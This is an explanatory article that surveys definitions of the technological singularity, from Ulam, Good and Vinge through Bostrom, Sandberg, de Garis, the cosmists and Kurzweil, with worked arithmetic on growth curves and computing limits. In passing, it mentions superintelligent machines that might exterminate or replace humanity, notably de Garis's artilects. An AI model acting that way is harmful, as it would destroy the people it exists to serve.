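# Definitions of the Singularity as the Arrival of Godlike Technology

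## What "singularity" and "godlike technology" mean

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history that technology would bring about. Writers who use the term agree on little beyond that. Many mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human. Others mean a period in which technology improves at enormous speed, or a date past which nobody alive today could foresee events. A smaller group defines it by power over nature, meaning the ability to rebuild stars and galaxies, alter space and time, or make new universes. Some writers who define the singularity by intelligence or speed also predict these powers, but expect them to come later. The choice of definition determines what would count as a singularity and how soon one could happen.

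### Where the term came from

The earliest source is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) describes a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

The obituary has nothing more on the subject. Ulam put von Neumann's fear about science in quotation marks but not the remark about the singularity, so the wording may be Ulam's own. "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no value, not even infinity. Both men knew that meaning, but the obituary doesn't show whether either intended it.

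Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

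In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains how machines could design ever more intelligent successors. A machine better than humans at design can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and the sequence continues as long as each machine uses this ability.

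Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of intelligences greater than our own. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published a 900-word piece that Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first printed treatment of the idea. The piece predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compares the resulting transition to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought science fiction writers already felt the effect, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead had to include an intervening nuclear war to keep the story's world intelligible.

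The fullest statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. It lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

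### Two borrowed images

"Singularity" had one meaning in mathematics and another in physics before writers about the future borrowed from both. Their definitions tend to differ depending on which meaning they borrowed.

In mathematics, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains, a singularity is a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. A famous example concerns population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a curve to 24 estimates of human numbers over about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The futures researcher Anders Sandberg gives the form of the curve:

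N(t) = C / (T − t)

Here N is the population at time t, C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and N passes every finite number. This is a stronger claim than exponential growth, because an exponential curve doubles at regular intervals and so has a finite value on every date. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T.

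Von Foerster's T was Friday 13 November 2026. World population stopped following the curve decades before that date, after 1970 according to Sandberg and around 1993 according to IBTimes UK.

The same arithmetic works for computers that design computers. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

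2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In the case Chalmers works through, speed becomes infinite after four years. He adds that the laws of physics rule this out, though he thinks speed and intelligence might still go as far as physics permits. Sandberg treats infinities in growth models similarly. In theories of gravity, infinities mark where the theory no longer applies. An infinity in a growth model is probably a sign that the pattern of growth will change near that date because of some factor the model leaves out.

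People who start from this image tend to define the singularity as the time when progress becomes extremely fast. This definition does not specify who or what is doing the inventing.

The second image is the black hole. When a large enough star collapses, its gravity becomes so strong that light cannot escape. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) distinguishes the event horizon, where light and everything else disappears from view, from the singularity proper at the centre. Brand, citing Stephen Hawking, says that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future break down at the singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity more carefully, as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. It adds that physicists often regard the geometrical kind as an end or "edge"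 of spacetime.

Vinge's *Omni* piece compares the singularity to the centre of a black hole, but the horizon better fits his idea of a future that nobody can see into beforehand. A horizon also depends on where the observer stands. According to general relativity, a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. Similarly, people living through this kind of singularity might find each day's events quite intelligible, and only those looking ahead from an earlier date would have been unable to foresee them. In this image, the singularity is the date beyond which prediction fails, usually called the "prediction horizon".

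Vinge later loosened both comparisons. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) describes a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite. (A line with a sharp corner has a singularity in this sense, even though its height stays finite.) He describes a physical singularity as a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. "Less knowable" is much weaker than "impenetrable", the word he used in 1983.

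An older use comes from the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny cause decides between very different outcomes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his example of a rock balanced on a mountainside. Prediction fails there because the outcome depends on something too small to measure, whereas for Vinge it fails because the minds making the decisions would be beyond our understanding.

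None of these images involves power over matter, so a reader could accept all of them without having an opinion on whether anyone will ever dismantle a star.

### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea properly criticised. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports inviting 34 people to comment on it, of whom 13 did. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained that authors used the word for different things, and that sometimes a single author did so on different occasions. Bostrom picked out three:

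- **Verticality**: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability**: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of what Vinge meant by "singularity". If superhuman machines arrived and technology raced ahead, but people had foreseen the results fairly well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

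One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Human engineers with better tools might speed technology up without any superhuman mind. A superhuman mind might appear but make slow progress, because experiments and building factories take time. Prediction might fail for reasons unrelated to either. Bostrom's wording of the second claim is also narrower than Vinge's idea, since two of Vinge's four routes involve improved human beings.

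Bostrom considered two mixed cases involving nanotechnology, by which he meant the ability to manufacture almost anything from molecules up. With nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because the design problems would be huge and it would take several years before most things were made that way. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there might still be a singularity. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, though the Earth would not turn into a giant computer within days. His conclusion in both cases seems to depend on how fast the world would change, and superintelligence seems to matter because it would make that change fast.

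He wanted to remove Unpredictability from the definition altogether. Taken strictly, it means that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, so nobody would have a reason to try to make the event go well. He also thought some things were predictable. For example, a superintelligence would probably begin to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

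That last forecast is about power on a very large scale, and none of the three claims includes it. All three could be true of a civilisation that never left the Earth.

### Three grades of godlike technology

"Godlike technology" covers abilities that differ enormously in scale and in how well physics supports them. Three grades are enough to distinguish them.

The first is building things atom by atom. The standard example is the assembler, a molecular machine that could put atoms together as instructed and copy itself. Living cells already assemble proteins from smaller molecules, so the general idea is plausible, but it is much less clear how many other things a machine could make that way. Brand reports that nanotechnology enthusiasts expected the "assembler breakthrough" itself to be the turning point.

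The second grade is reorganising matter on an astronomical scale. One proposal, the Matrioshka brain, would turn the planets of a solar system into shells of computing machinery nested around the star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. This breaks no known law of physics, but it would take a great deal of material and time. The speed of light also limits how quickly such work could spread. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody starting from Earth could rework all of it in less than tens of thousands of years.

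The third grade is altering or making universes. For example, someone might make a baby universe by causing a region of space to inflate until it separates from the original universe. The physics of this is speculative. This grade belongs to the "Transcension", one of the versions of the singularity that Sandberg distinguished.

"Godlike" describes what the technology can do. Writers on the singularity also use religious language about minds, which is a separate matter. Good guessed that humanity would probably construct "the *deus ex machina* in his own image", a joke in which the god is an intelligent machine. Vinge's 1993 essay ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension. A mind could be godlike in Dyson's sense without having any more control over the stars than we do.

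### Defining features and expected results

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon passes in front of the Sun, and birds often fall silent during one. The Moon's position is a defining feature, which must be present for the event to count as an eclipse. The silence is an expected result, so if the birds keep singing, the eclipse has still taken place and only the forecast about the birds was wrong.

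Vinge's singularity has the same structure. The 1993 essay attributes the change to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and says that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Large powers would follow because greater intelligence would make progress much faster. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century, and immortality would be achievable if things went well. Vinge now thought that even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, would belong to posthuman beings.

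Vinge also considered what would happen if technology became very powerful without producing superhuman intelligence. He expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Very powerful hardware might bring what looked like a golden age, but without an intellectual runaway there would be no singularity. In the 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that he and von Neumann had both imagined technology making the future unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

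Vinge said in the same interview that the future would be in some sense unknowable *because* the creative impetus would no longer come from us, which helps with Bostrom's question. It makes unpredictability a consequence of superhuman intelligence. If such intelligence arrived and the future stayed predictable, there would still have been a singularity, and Vinge would have been partly wrong about it. Bostrom had reason to ask, though, because the 1993 essay is less clear. Right after naming the event, it describes a point where "our models must be discarded", which reads like part of the definition.

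The choice of definition affects when the singularity happens, and whether it happens at all. Suppose a superhuman mind appears in some year, its successors finish a Matrioshka brain a thousand years later, and nobody ever makes a universe. By Vinge's definition, the singularity happens when the superhuman mind appears. If the defining feature is the second grade of godlike technology, it happens a thousand years later, and if it is the third, it never happens.

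## The definition that puts universe-making first

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, connected universe-making with the definition of the singularity in a short comment on Vinge's idea for the 1998 symposium that Hanson edited. In it, he relayed three versions of the singularity that Sandberg had distinguished.

The first is the Transcension, in which people turn into something "completely different and unknowable", either by augmentation (adding technology to their brains and bodies) or by uploading (copying their minds into computers). The second is the Inflexion Point, when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. The third is the Wall, another name for the prediction horizon.

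The Transcension and the Wall look alike because both make the future impossible to foresee. Broderick thought the resemblance was only a side effect of our ignorance. The Wall does not imply, "as Transcension can", that people will go on to engineer spacetime, bud off new universes and rewrite the laws of physics. He added that the transhumanist Mitchell Porter called all this "the Vastening". (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.) Broderick paraphrased Sandberg's three versions and quoted him directly only on the dangers of the first, so the list of powers may be Broderick's own addition.

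Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, had doubted that superhuman minds could work out why anything exists. Vinge didn't expect them to either. He put such feats in "a different category of progress" from the one he was describing, though they no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

### What Transcension requires

Broderick wrote that Transcension *can* imply these powers, not that it does. If everyone uploaded, became something no present-day human could understand, and spent the next billion years inside a computer the size of the Moon, that would be a Transcension even though nobody had made a universe. And if physicists with ordinary human brains learned to make a baby universe using some enormous machine, they would have one of the powers of the Vastening without anyone having transcended.

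So the change in what people are defines Transcension. The third grade of godlike technology is at most an expected result, and the word "can" may mean only that Transcension doesn't rule it out.

The unknowability of transcended beings is also in tension with their powers, because if they are completely unknowable, nobody can know that they would make universes. One way out is to separate what they could do from what they would choose to do. A beginner facing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win and knows that no rook will move diagonally. We might similarly learn from physics something about the abilities of transcended beings while remaining ignorant of their thoughts and aims. But then they are not completely unknowable, and the argument for each power has to come from physics rather than from how strange the beings are.

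A definition that put universe-making first would have to use the Vastening instead, and define the singularity as the point at which someone can engineer spacetime, make new universes and rewrite the laws of physics. Broderick did not propose this as a definition. In his own contribution to the symposium, Porter suggested listing the questions on which singularity scenarios differ and making a table with a cell for every combination of answers. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he joked that he had found out what would happen by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. One of the results he gave was that change would go on accelerating forever.

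The word "vastening" may come from the novelist David Zindell, whose *Neverness* (1988) is set in a galaxy ruled largely by computer brains called gods. Sandberg (2001) used it in the title of an essay, *The Vastening of David Zindell*, for a book that Broderick edited.

The Vastening would need more work as a definition, because Broderick listed three items and didn't say whether one of them would be enough. Rewriting physical law is the hardest of the three to make sense of. In many theories, some of the quantities that we treat as constants depend on the state of a field, so a technology that altered the field in some region would change the laws that seem to hold there, while the deeper laws governing the field stayed the same. Changing the deepest laws would be much odder, because a technology works by relying on laws. Any procedure for changing the deepest ones would have to follow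 some rule, and that rule would then have a better claim to be the deepest law. If the Vastening includes rewriting physics, this is probably best understood as changing the laws that seem to hold in a region.

### Who transcends

In Broderick's summary, "we" become more than human, so humans are the ones who transcend, either by augmenting themselves with machines or by uploading into them. His wording would not cover a world in which computers became superhuman while people stayed as they are.

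Sandberg's own web page on the singularity describes something similar. It says the term has no clear definition but usually means a time when change is too fast to imagine from our present perspective and "when humanity will become posthumanity". His later list of definitions, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), is broader. Its closest entry to Transcension is "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation, such as humanity being succeeded by posthuman or artificial intelligences. These successors could be humanity's descendants or competitors that wiped it out. The entry doesn't mention engineering spacetime or making universes.

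Together, the earlier and later descriptions define a Transcension as an event in which humans become, or give way to, something whose powers we cannot know. More and Kurzweil separate these two outcomes in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. They treat the case in which superintelligent AI drives the change and leaves humans behind as a distinct kind, which they associate with the roboticist Hans Moravec. They say that humans have no guaranteed place in it.

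"Transcension" has also had other meanings. Peter McCluskey, another contributor to the symposium, suggested renaming the singularity in general "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because the mathematical word encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Vinge liked "the transcendence", although he noted its religious associations. Neither was referring to making universes. John Smart's later "transcension hypothesis" concerns advanced civilisations that turn inward towards very small and dense structures instead of spreading through space.

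### Sandberg's warning

In the passage Broderick quoted, Sandberg called Transcension the most dangerous of the three versions because it is the most overwhelming. He thought discussions often ended with someone declaring that nothing about the world after the singularity could be predicted, much as a religious believer might appeal to the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless, because they came to see the event as Destiny, all-powerful and inevitable.

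Sandberg had been making similar complaints for some time on the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists discussed the singularity in the 1990s. *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996) quotes him as saying too many members thought the singularity was inevitable and easy. He saw no more support for its inevitability than for the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked to see a well-researched paper if there was one.

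McCluskey objected that he found the idea highly motivating, because the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a friendly future and a hostile one. Sandberg (1996) replied that this might be true of McCluskey, but guessed that 95% of people would react passively. He thought that being told individuals can change the entire future would frighten them, and that they would probably ask politicians to make sure it never happened.

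The following summer he gained some support from an opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the list's keenest advocates of the singularity, had found it incredible that anyone could read about it and then just wait for it to happen. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) reports that a professor had read his essay on the subject, liked it, and talked of perhaps retiring. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea could lead to passivity and asked how to present it differently. Sandberg (1997) answered by distinguishing passive optimism, the belief that things will get better, from dynamic optimism, the belief that we can make them better.

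This evidence is weak. The 95% was a guess, and the professor is a single case. Neither shows whether Transcension is worse than the other two versions, because McCluskey and Yudkowsky were discussing the effects of superhuman intelligence, not universe-making.

The charge about ending discussion doesn't seem specific to Transcension either. Hanson used Sandberg's comparison with the will of God against Vinge, whose idea belongs mostly with the Wall. He complained that calling the future "unknowable" had kept many capable people from thinking about it, and that Vinge's fans rebuked those who tried. Anyone who says the future is unknowable can end a discussion this way, whatever powers they expect the future to bring. Transcension does predict a larger change, which makes the charge about helplessness more plausible.

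Sandberg (1999) later attributed the problem to a combination of beliefs: that something enormous will happen in our lifetime, that it must happen, and that it will involve nanotechnology, AI or uploading. People who held all of these tended to dismiss counterarguments because the beings involved would be too clever for present-day reasoning to apply. They also treated a complicated process, comparable to the industrial revolution, as a single thing. He wanted better analysis of possible futures, partly because it might change which one came about.

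Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 symposium comes close to what Sandberg described. In it, he wrote that a singularity happens to every intelligent species that doesn't destroy itself first. He answered the question of what life will be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would side with the singularity over humanity if he had to choose. (He later reversed his position and became known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.) But at the time he wanted to build the AI himself rather than wait for it, and wrote that the singularity would happen when people made it happen.

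### Writers who kept asking

Several people went on to say what the beings after a singularity could and couldn't do, so the idea doesn't always end inquiry.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, also writing for the symposium, discussed the claim that after the singularity anything the laws of physics allow would become possible. He argued that even if this is true, much remains to be discovered, because we don't know what the laws allow. He gave several examples of limits. Faster-than-light signals would let people send messages into the past, so they are very probably impossible. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, though the proof needed only facts known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. These limits would apply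 to a superhuman machine too, and they can be established without knowing how the machine works.

Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal a human can state would be attainable, as long as success could be objectively measured. This is a rare attempt to define nearly unlimited power exactly. He later accepted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that would still be unattainable.

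In the discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney reconsidered the common comparison of humans trying to understand posthumans to insects trying to understand humans. Insects know nothing of human society, but a butterfly that avoids large animals is acting on a correct model of people as possible threats. Lice and cockroaches do well among humans. Finney concluded that we might predict posthuman behaviour in simple respects that matter to us, while missing almost everything else about it.

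Some writers made Transcension itself their subject. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) calls it probable and asks how people should manage technology and society in the meantime, so expecting a Transcension led Goertzel to plan. Orion's Arm, a fictional universe with many authors, has glossary entries on "ascending" to higher levels of mind. One covers modifications that let people keep their old goals after ascending. Another, which Sandberg helped to write, gives reasons why some would refuse to ascend. Fiction isn't evidence that any of this would happen, but these entries show that writers could still think about the subject.

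### De Garis's artilects

*The Artilect War* (2005), by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, describes godlike machines and the human conflict that he expects over building them. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect, a machine far more intelligent than any human. De Garis often puts the difference at a factor of trillions of trillions, from arithmetic that runs roughly as follows. An object small enough to hold in the hand contains about 10²⁵ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would perform

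10²⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴⁰ switches per second.

He estimates the human brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which makes the object 10²⁴ times faster.

The result measures speed, and de Garis needs a further argument that the speed would become intelligence. Heat is another difficulty. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so if every switch erased one, the object would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. De Garis relies on reversible computing, which in principle avoids most of this heat by not erasing information, but nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near this scale.

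De Garis expects people to divide over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" want to build them and consider it almost a duty, while "Terrans" want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity. He predicts a war between the two sides late this century that could kill billions. A third group, the "Cyborgists", would become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Their plan is much closer to Broderick's Transcension than the Cosmists' plan is, because former humans would hold the powers instead of machines.

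De Garis imagines artilects growing to the size of asteroids and larger, which would put them at the second grade of godlike technology. In his 2011 essay *From Cosmism to Deism*, he goes on to the third grade, arguing that if our artilects might eventually be able to make universes, an earlier artilect may have made ours. But he doesn't use these powers to define the singularity. He calls the central issue "species dominance", meaning whether humans or machines should be the dominant species, and that question would arise long before anyone could make a universe.

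De Garis's book also counts against the idea that expecting godlike beings makes people helpless. In his scenario, people fight because nobody can be sure how artilects would treat humans.

### Prisco, Goertzel and the cosmists

Giulio Prisco and Ben Goertzel's cosmism is a different movement from that of de Garis's Cosmists. Prisco and Goertzel took the name from Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who hoped humanity would spread through space and overcome death. In 2008 Prisco helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a transhumanist group that wanted to fill the universe with benign intelligence. Its members thought natural beings much like gods might come to exist in the far future, but did not believe in a supernatural creator.

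Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) includes ten "Cosmist convictions", written mostly by Prisco. They begin with the prediction that people will merge with technology. Some will remain human, while others will grow into forms of intelligence far beyond the human. Conscious AI will also exist, and some uploaded people will merge with it or with one another. The powers therefore belong to humans, machines and mixtures of the two, and the manifesto predicts that these distinctions will matter less and less.

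The later convictions predict that "we" will spread to the stars and that intelligent life will become the main influence on how the cosmos evolves, which is the second grade on the largest scale. They also predict "spacetime engineering" and a scientific "future magic" beyond present understanding, which would eventually let people bring back the dead by copying them into the future. Spacetime engineering is the first item in Broderick's description of the Vastening and belongs to the third grade. Making new universes is not among the ten convictions. The virtual worlds they describe could contain conscious beings, but would run on computers inside this universe.

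None of the ten convictions mentions a singularity. They describe a merger with technology that is already under way and accelerating, with no date or event to mark the arrival of the greatest powers. If a singularity has to be a turning point, a reader could accept all ten convictions and still think it will never happen.

The convictions describe these powers more specifically than Broderick did, but they don't explain how spacetime engineering would work or what evidence would count against it. Most are phrased as things "we will" do, which conveys little sense of helplessness but keeps the sense of destiny that Sandberg objected to.

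## Kurzweil's account: a universe filled with intelligence

Like the cosmists, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Unlike them, he calls one part of this process the singularity and gives it a date. He also estimates how much computing power each stage would bring, so readers can check many of his forecasts with arithmetic.

### The definition and the six epochs

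*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) repeats the definition in almost the same words, but refers to human existence "on this planet". A civilisation that never left the Earth could satisfy either version.

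He expects such a period because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of biological or technological evolution produces better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. He estimated in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. Eventually the tools would include better minds. Scientists who were a million times more intelligent and thought a million times faster could do a century's work in an hour, and they would spend some of that effort making themselves even faster.

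Kurzweil places the singularity in a history of the universe with six epochs. Information takes a new form in each one, and evolution uses the methods of one epoch to create the next:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** Living things store information in DNA.
3. **Brains.** Animals store it in patterns of nerve cells.
4. **Technology.** People store it in the designs of hardware and software.
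5. **The merger of human technology with human intelligence.** People add the speed and memory of machines to their own brains.
6. **The Universe Wakes Up.** The merged intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows.

In Kurzweil's account, the singularity begins with the fifth epoch. The sixth comes "in the aftermath of the Singularity", and nobody reorganises matter on an astronomical scale until then. The second grade of godlike technology is therefore an expected result of the singularity. If human life changed as he predicts but nobody ever went further than Mars, the singularity would still have happened, and he would have been wrong about the sixth epoch.

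His wording doesn't always fit this reading. He writes that the singularity itself will spread to the rest of the universe in the sixth epoch, and his list of what it involves ends with the whole universe saturated with intelligence. But he dates the singularity to 2045, and light from the Andromeda galaxy takes 2.5 million years to reach us, so he can't have meant that people would fill the universe by then. He seems to use "singularity" mainly for the transformation of human life, and sometimes more loosely for everything that follows.

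### Why 2045

Kurzweil measured intelligence in calculations per second. He estimated that a computer could do the work of one human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would equal 10²⁶. He expected the world to be adding at least that much computing capacity every year in the early 2030s. He did not count this as the singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly.

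By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would add

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second,

which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose 2045 for this reason.

Kurzweil's date marks the point where a smooth curve crosses a threshold he picked, and nothing in the arithmetic makes a billion special. A threshold of a million times human capacity would have made the date only four or five years earlier, because on his figures the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles more than twice a year between the early 2030s and 2045.

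A more important issue is that Kurzweil is counting calculations, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that speed alone brings intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts a remark of Vinge's to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Kurzweil took this problem into account. He expected scientists to learn the brain's methods by studying it in detail, and allowed about a decade longer for the software than for the hardware.

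### The 2024 version

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He also keeps the six epochs, the last of which is the spread of intelligence through the universe. But he now defines the singularity as the event in which people use nanotechnology to connect their brains to artificial neurons running on remote computers, and so gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

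Fast technological change is part of the singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 definition, but in his 2024 definition it is the cause. Neither definition requires anyone to rebuild a star. Still, the same future could count as a singularity under one and not the other. Suppose that by 2045 AI has ended disease and most work, but nobody has connected a brain to a computer. Human life would have changed quickly and irreversibly, so this would probably be a singularity under the 2005 definition. It would not be one under the 2024 definition, which requires people to merge with technology.

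Kurzweil has also made dated predictions about how long people will live. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people would get back a full year of life expectancy for each year that passed. Becker also recalls his 2009 claim that technology could give him the body of a forty-year-old by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. Control over death was among the changes Kurzweil described in 2005, so delays in medicine, unlike delays in space travel, count against his date for the singularity.

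### What a kilogram of matter could compute

In the epilogue to the 2005 book, Kurzweil asks how singular the singularity would be. He answers that it would bring vast but not infinite computing power. He estimates that a one-kilogram "cold" computer could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, and the universe about 10⁹⁰.

His discussion of these limits draws on the work of Seth Lloyd, a professor at MIT. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from the fact that quantum mechanics limits how quickly a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. The more energy the system has, the faster it can change. With energy E, it can perform at most

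2E / πħ operations per second,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter, Einstein's E = mc² gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit comes to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. A computer could reach this speed only by turning its entire mass into energy and using all of that energy to compute. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would hold the energy inside one litre at around a billion degrees, and would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang.

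Kurzweil's 10⁴² is far below this limit, and he reaches it by a different route. He considers an ordinary one-kilogram rock, which has about 10²⁵ atoms. If each atom can store around a hundred bits and each bit can change 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is

10²⁷ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴² changes per second.

De Garis did the same calculation for his artilects, but with one bit per atom instead of a hundred. Kurzweil points out that the rock does all this without heating up. He thinks a computer made from a similar amount of matter could also stay cool if it used reversible computing.

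He admits that correcting errors poses a difficulty, because it erases information and so gives off heat. In his example, the computer makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations and so erases 10³² bits a second. At the minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, it would give off 300 billion watts, nearly a tenth of the electrical power the world uses. To give off only as much heat as an old light bulb, it could make only about one error in every 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 10⁴² figure breaks no law of physics, but a machine that reached it would stay cold only if it were far more reliable than the one in his example.

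The source of Kurzweil's figure for the universe, 10⁹⁰ operations per second, is less clear. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ is therefore an amount of memory rather than a speed, though Kurzweil may have reached the same number another way. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so Lloyd's total averages roughly 10¹⁰² operations per second, about a trillion times Kurzweil's figure.

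If anything, 10⁹⁰ calculations per second is a low estimate of what the universe's matter could do. At 10⁴² calculations per second per kilogram, reaching that rate would take 10⁴⁸ kilograms, less than a hundred-thousandth of the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

### Two estimates of the human brain

In the epilogue, Kurzweil also writes that the universe would be 10⁶⁰ times as powerful as all the human brains on Earth together, and the one-kilogram computer 10¹⁶ times. These statements seem to contradict each other. The first implies that humanity performs 10³⁰ calculations per second (10⁹⁰ ÷ 10⁶⁰), while the second implies 10²⁶ (10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁶), which is 10,000 times less.

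The endnotes explain the difference. Kurzweil has two estimates for a single brain. A computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a brain does, but perhaps 10¹⁹ to simulate every component of every nerve cell. With ten billion people, the comparisons are:

| Estimate for one brain | All human brains | One-kilogram computer | Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ times as powerful | 10⁶⁴ times as powerful |
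| 10¹⁹ | 10²⁹ | 10¹³ times as powerful | 10⁶¹ times as powerful |

Kurzweil used the lower estimate of the brain for the small computer and the higher one for the universe, where he also rounded 10⁶¹ down to 10⁶⁰, or five trillions multiplied together. Switching estimates accounts for a factor of 1,000, and rounding accounts for a factor of 10. The main text is confusing, but the calculation is correct.

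### From all human brains to 10⁹⁰

Going from 10²⁶ to 10⁹⁰ calculations per second is a 10⁶⁴-fold increase, or about 213 doublings. At one doubling a year, starting in the early 2030s, a civilisation would get there in the 2240s. Kurzweil himself expects faster growth, reaching 10⁶⁰ calculations per second by 2099.

Matter would not be in short supply by then. At 10⁴² for each kilogram, 10⁶⁰ calculations per second would need 10¹⁸ kilograms, about the mass of an asteroid 90 kilometres across. The difficulty comes later, when a civilisation has used up the matter nearby and has to go further for more. In a review of growth models, Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that if nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space that anyone can reach in time t is at most

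V = 4πc³t³ / 3,

where c is the speed of light. This volume grows as the cube of time, and an exponential curve eventually overtakes any cube.

A sphere expanding at the speed of light doubles in volume whenever the time since it began expanding increases by 26%. After four years, the next doubling takes about a year. After 200 years it takes 52 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Computing power can't keep doubling every year if the supply of matter grows this slowly.

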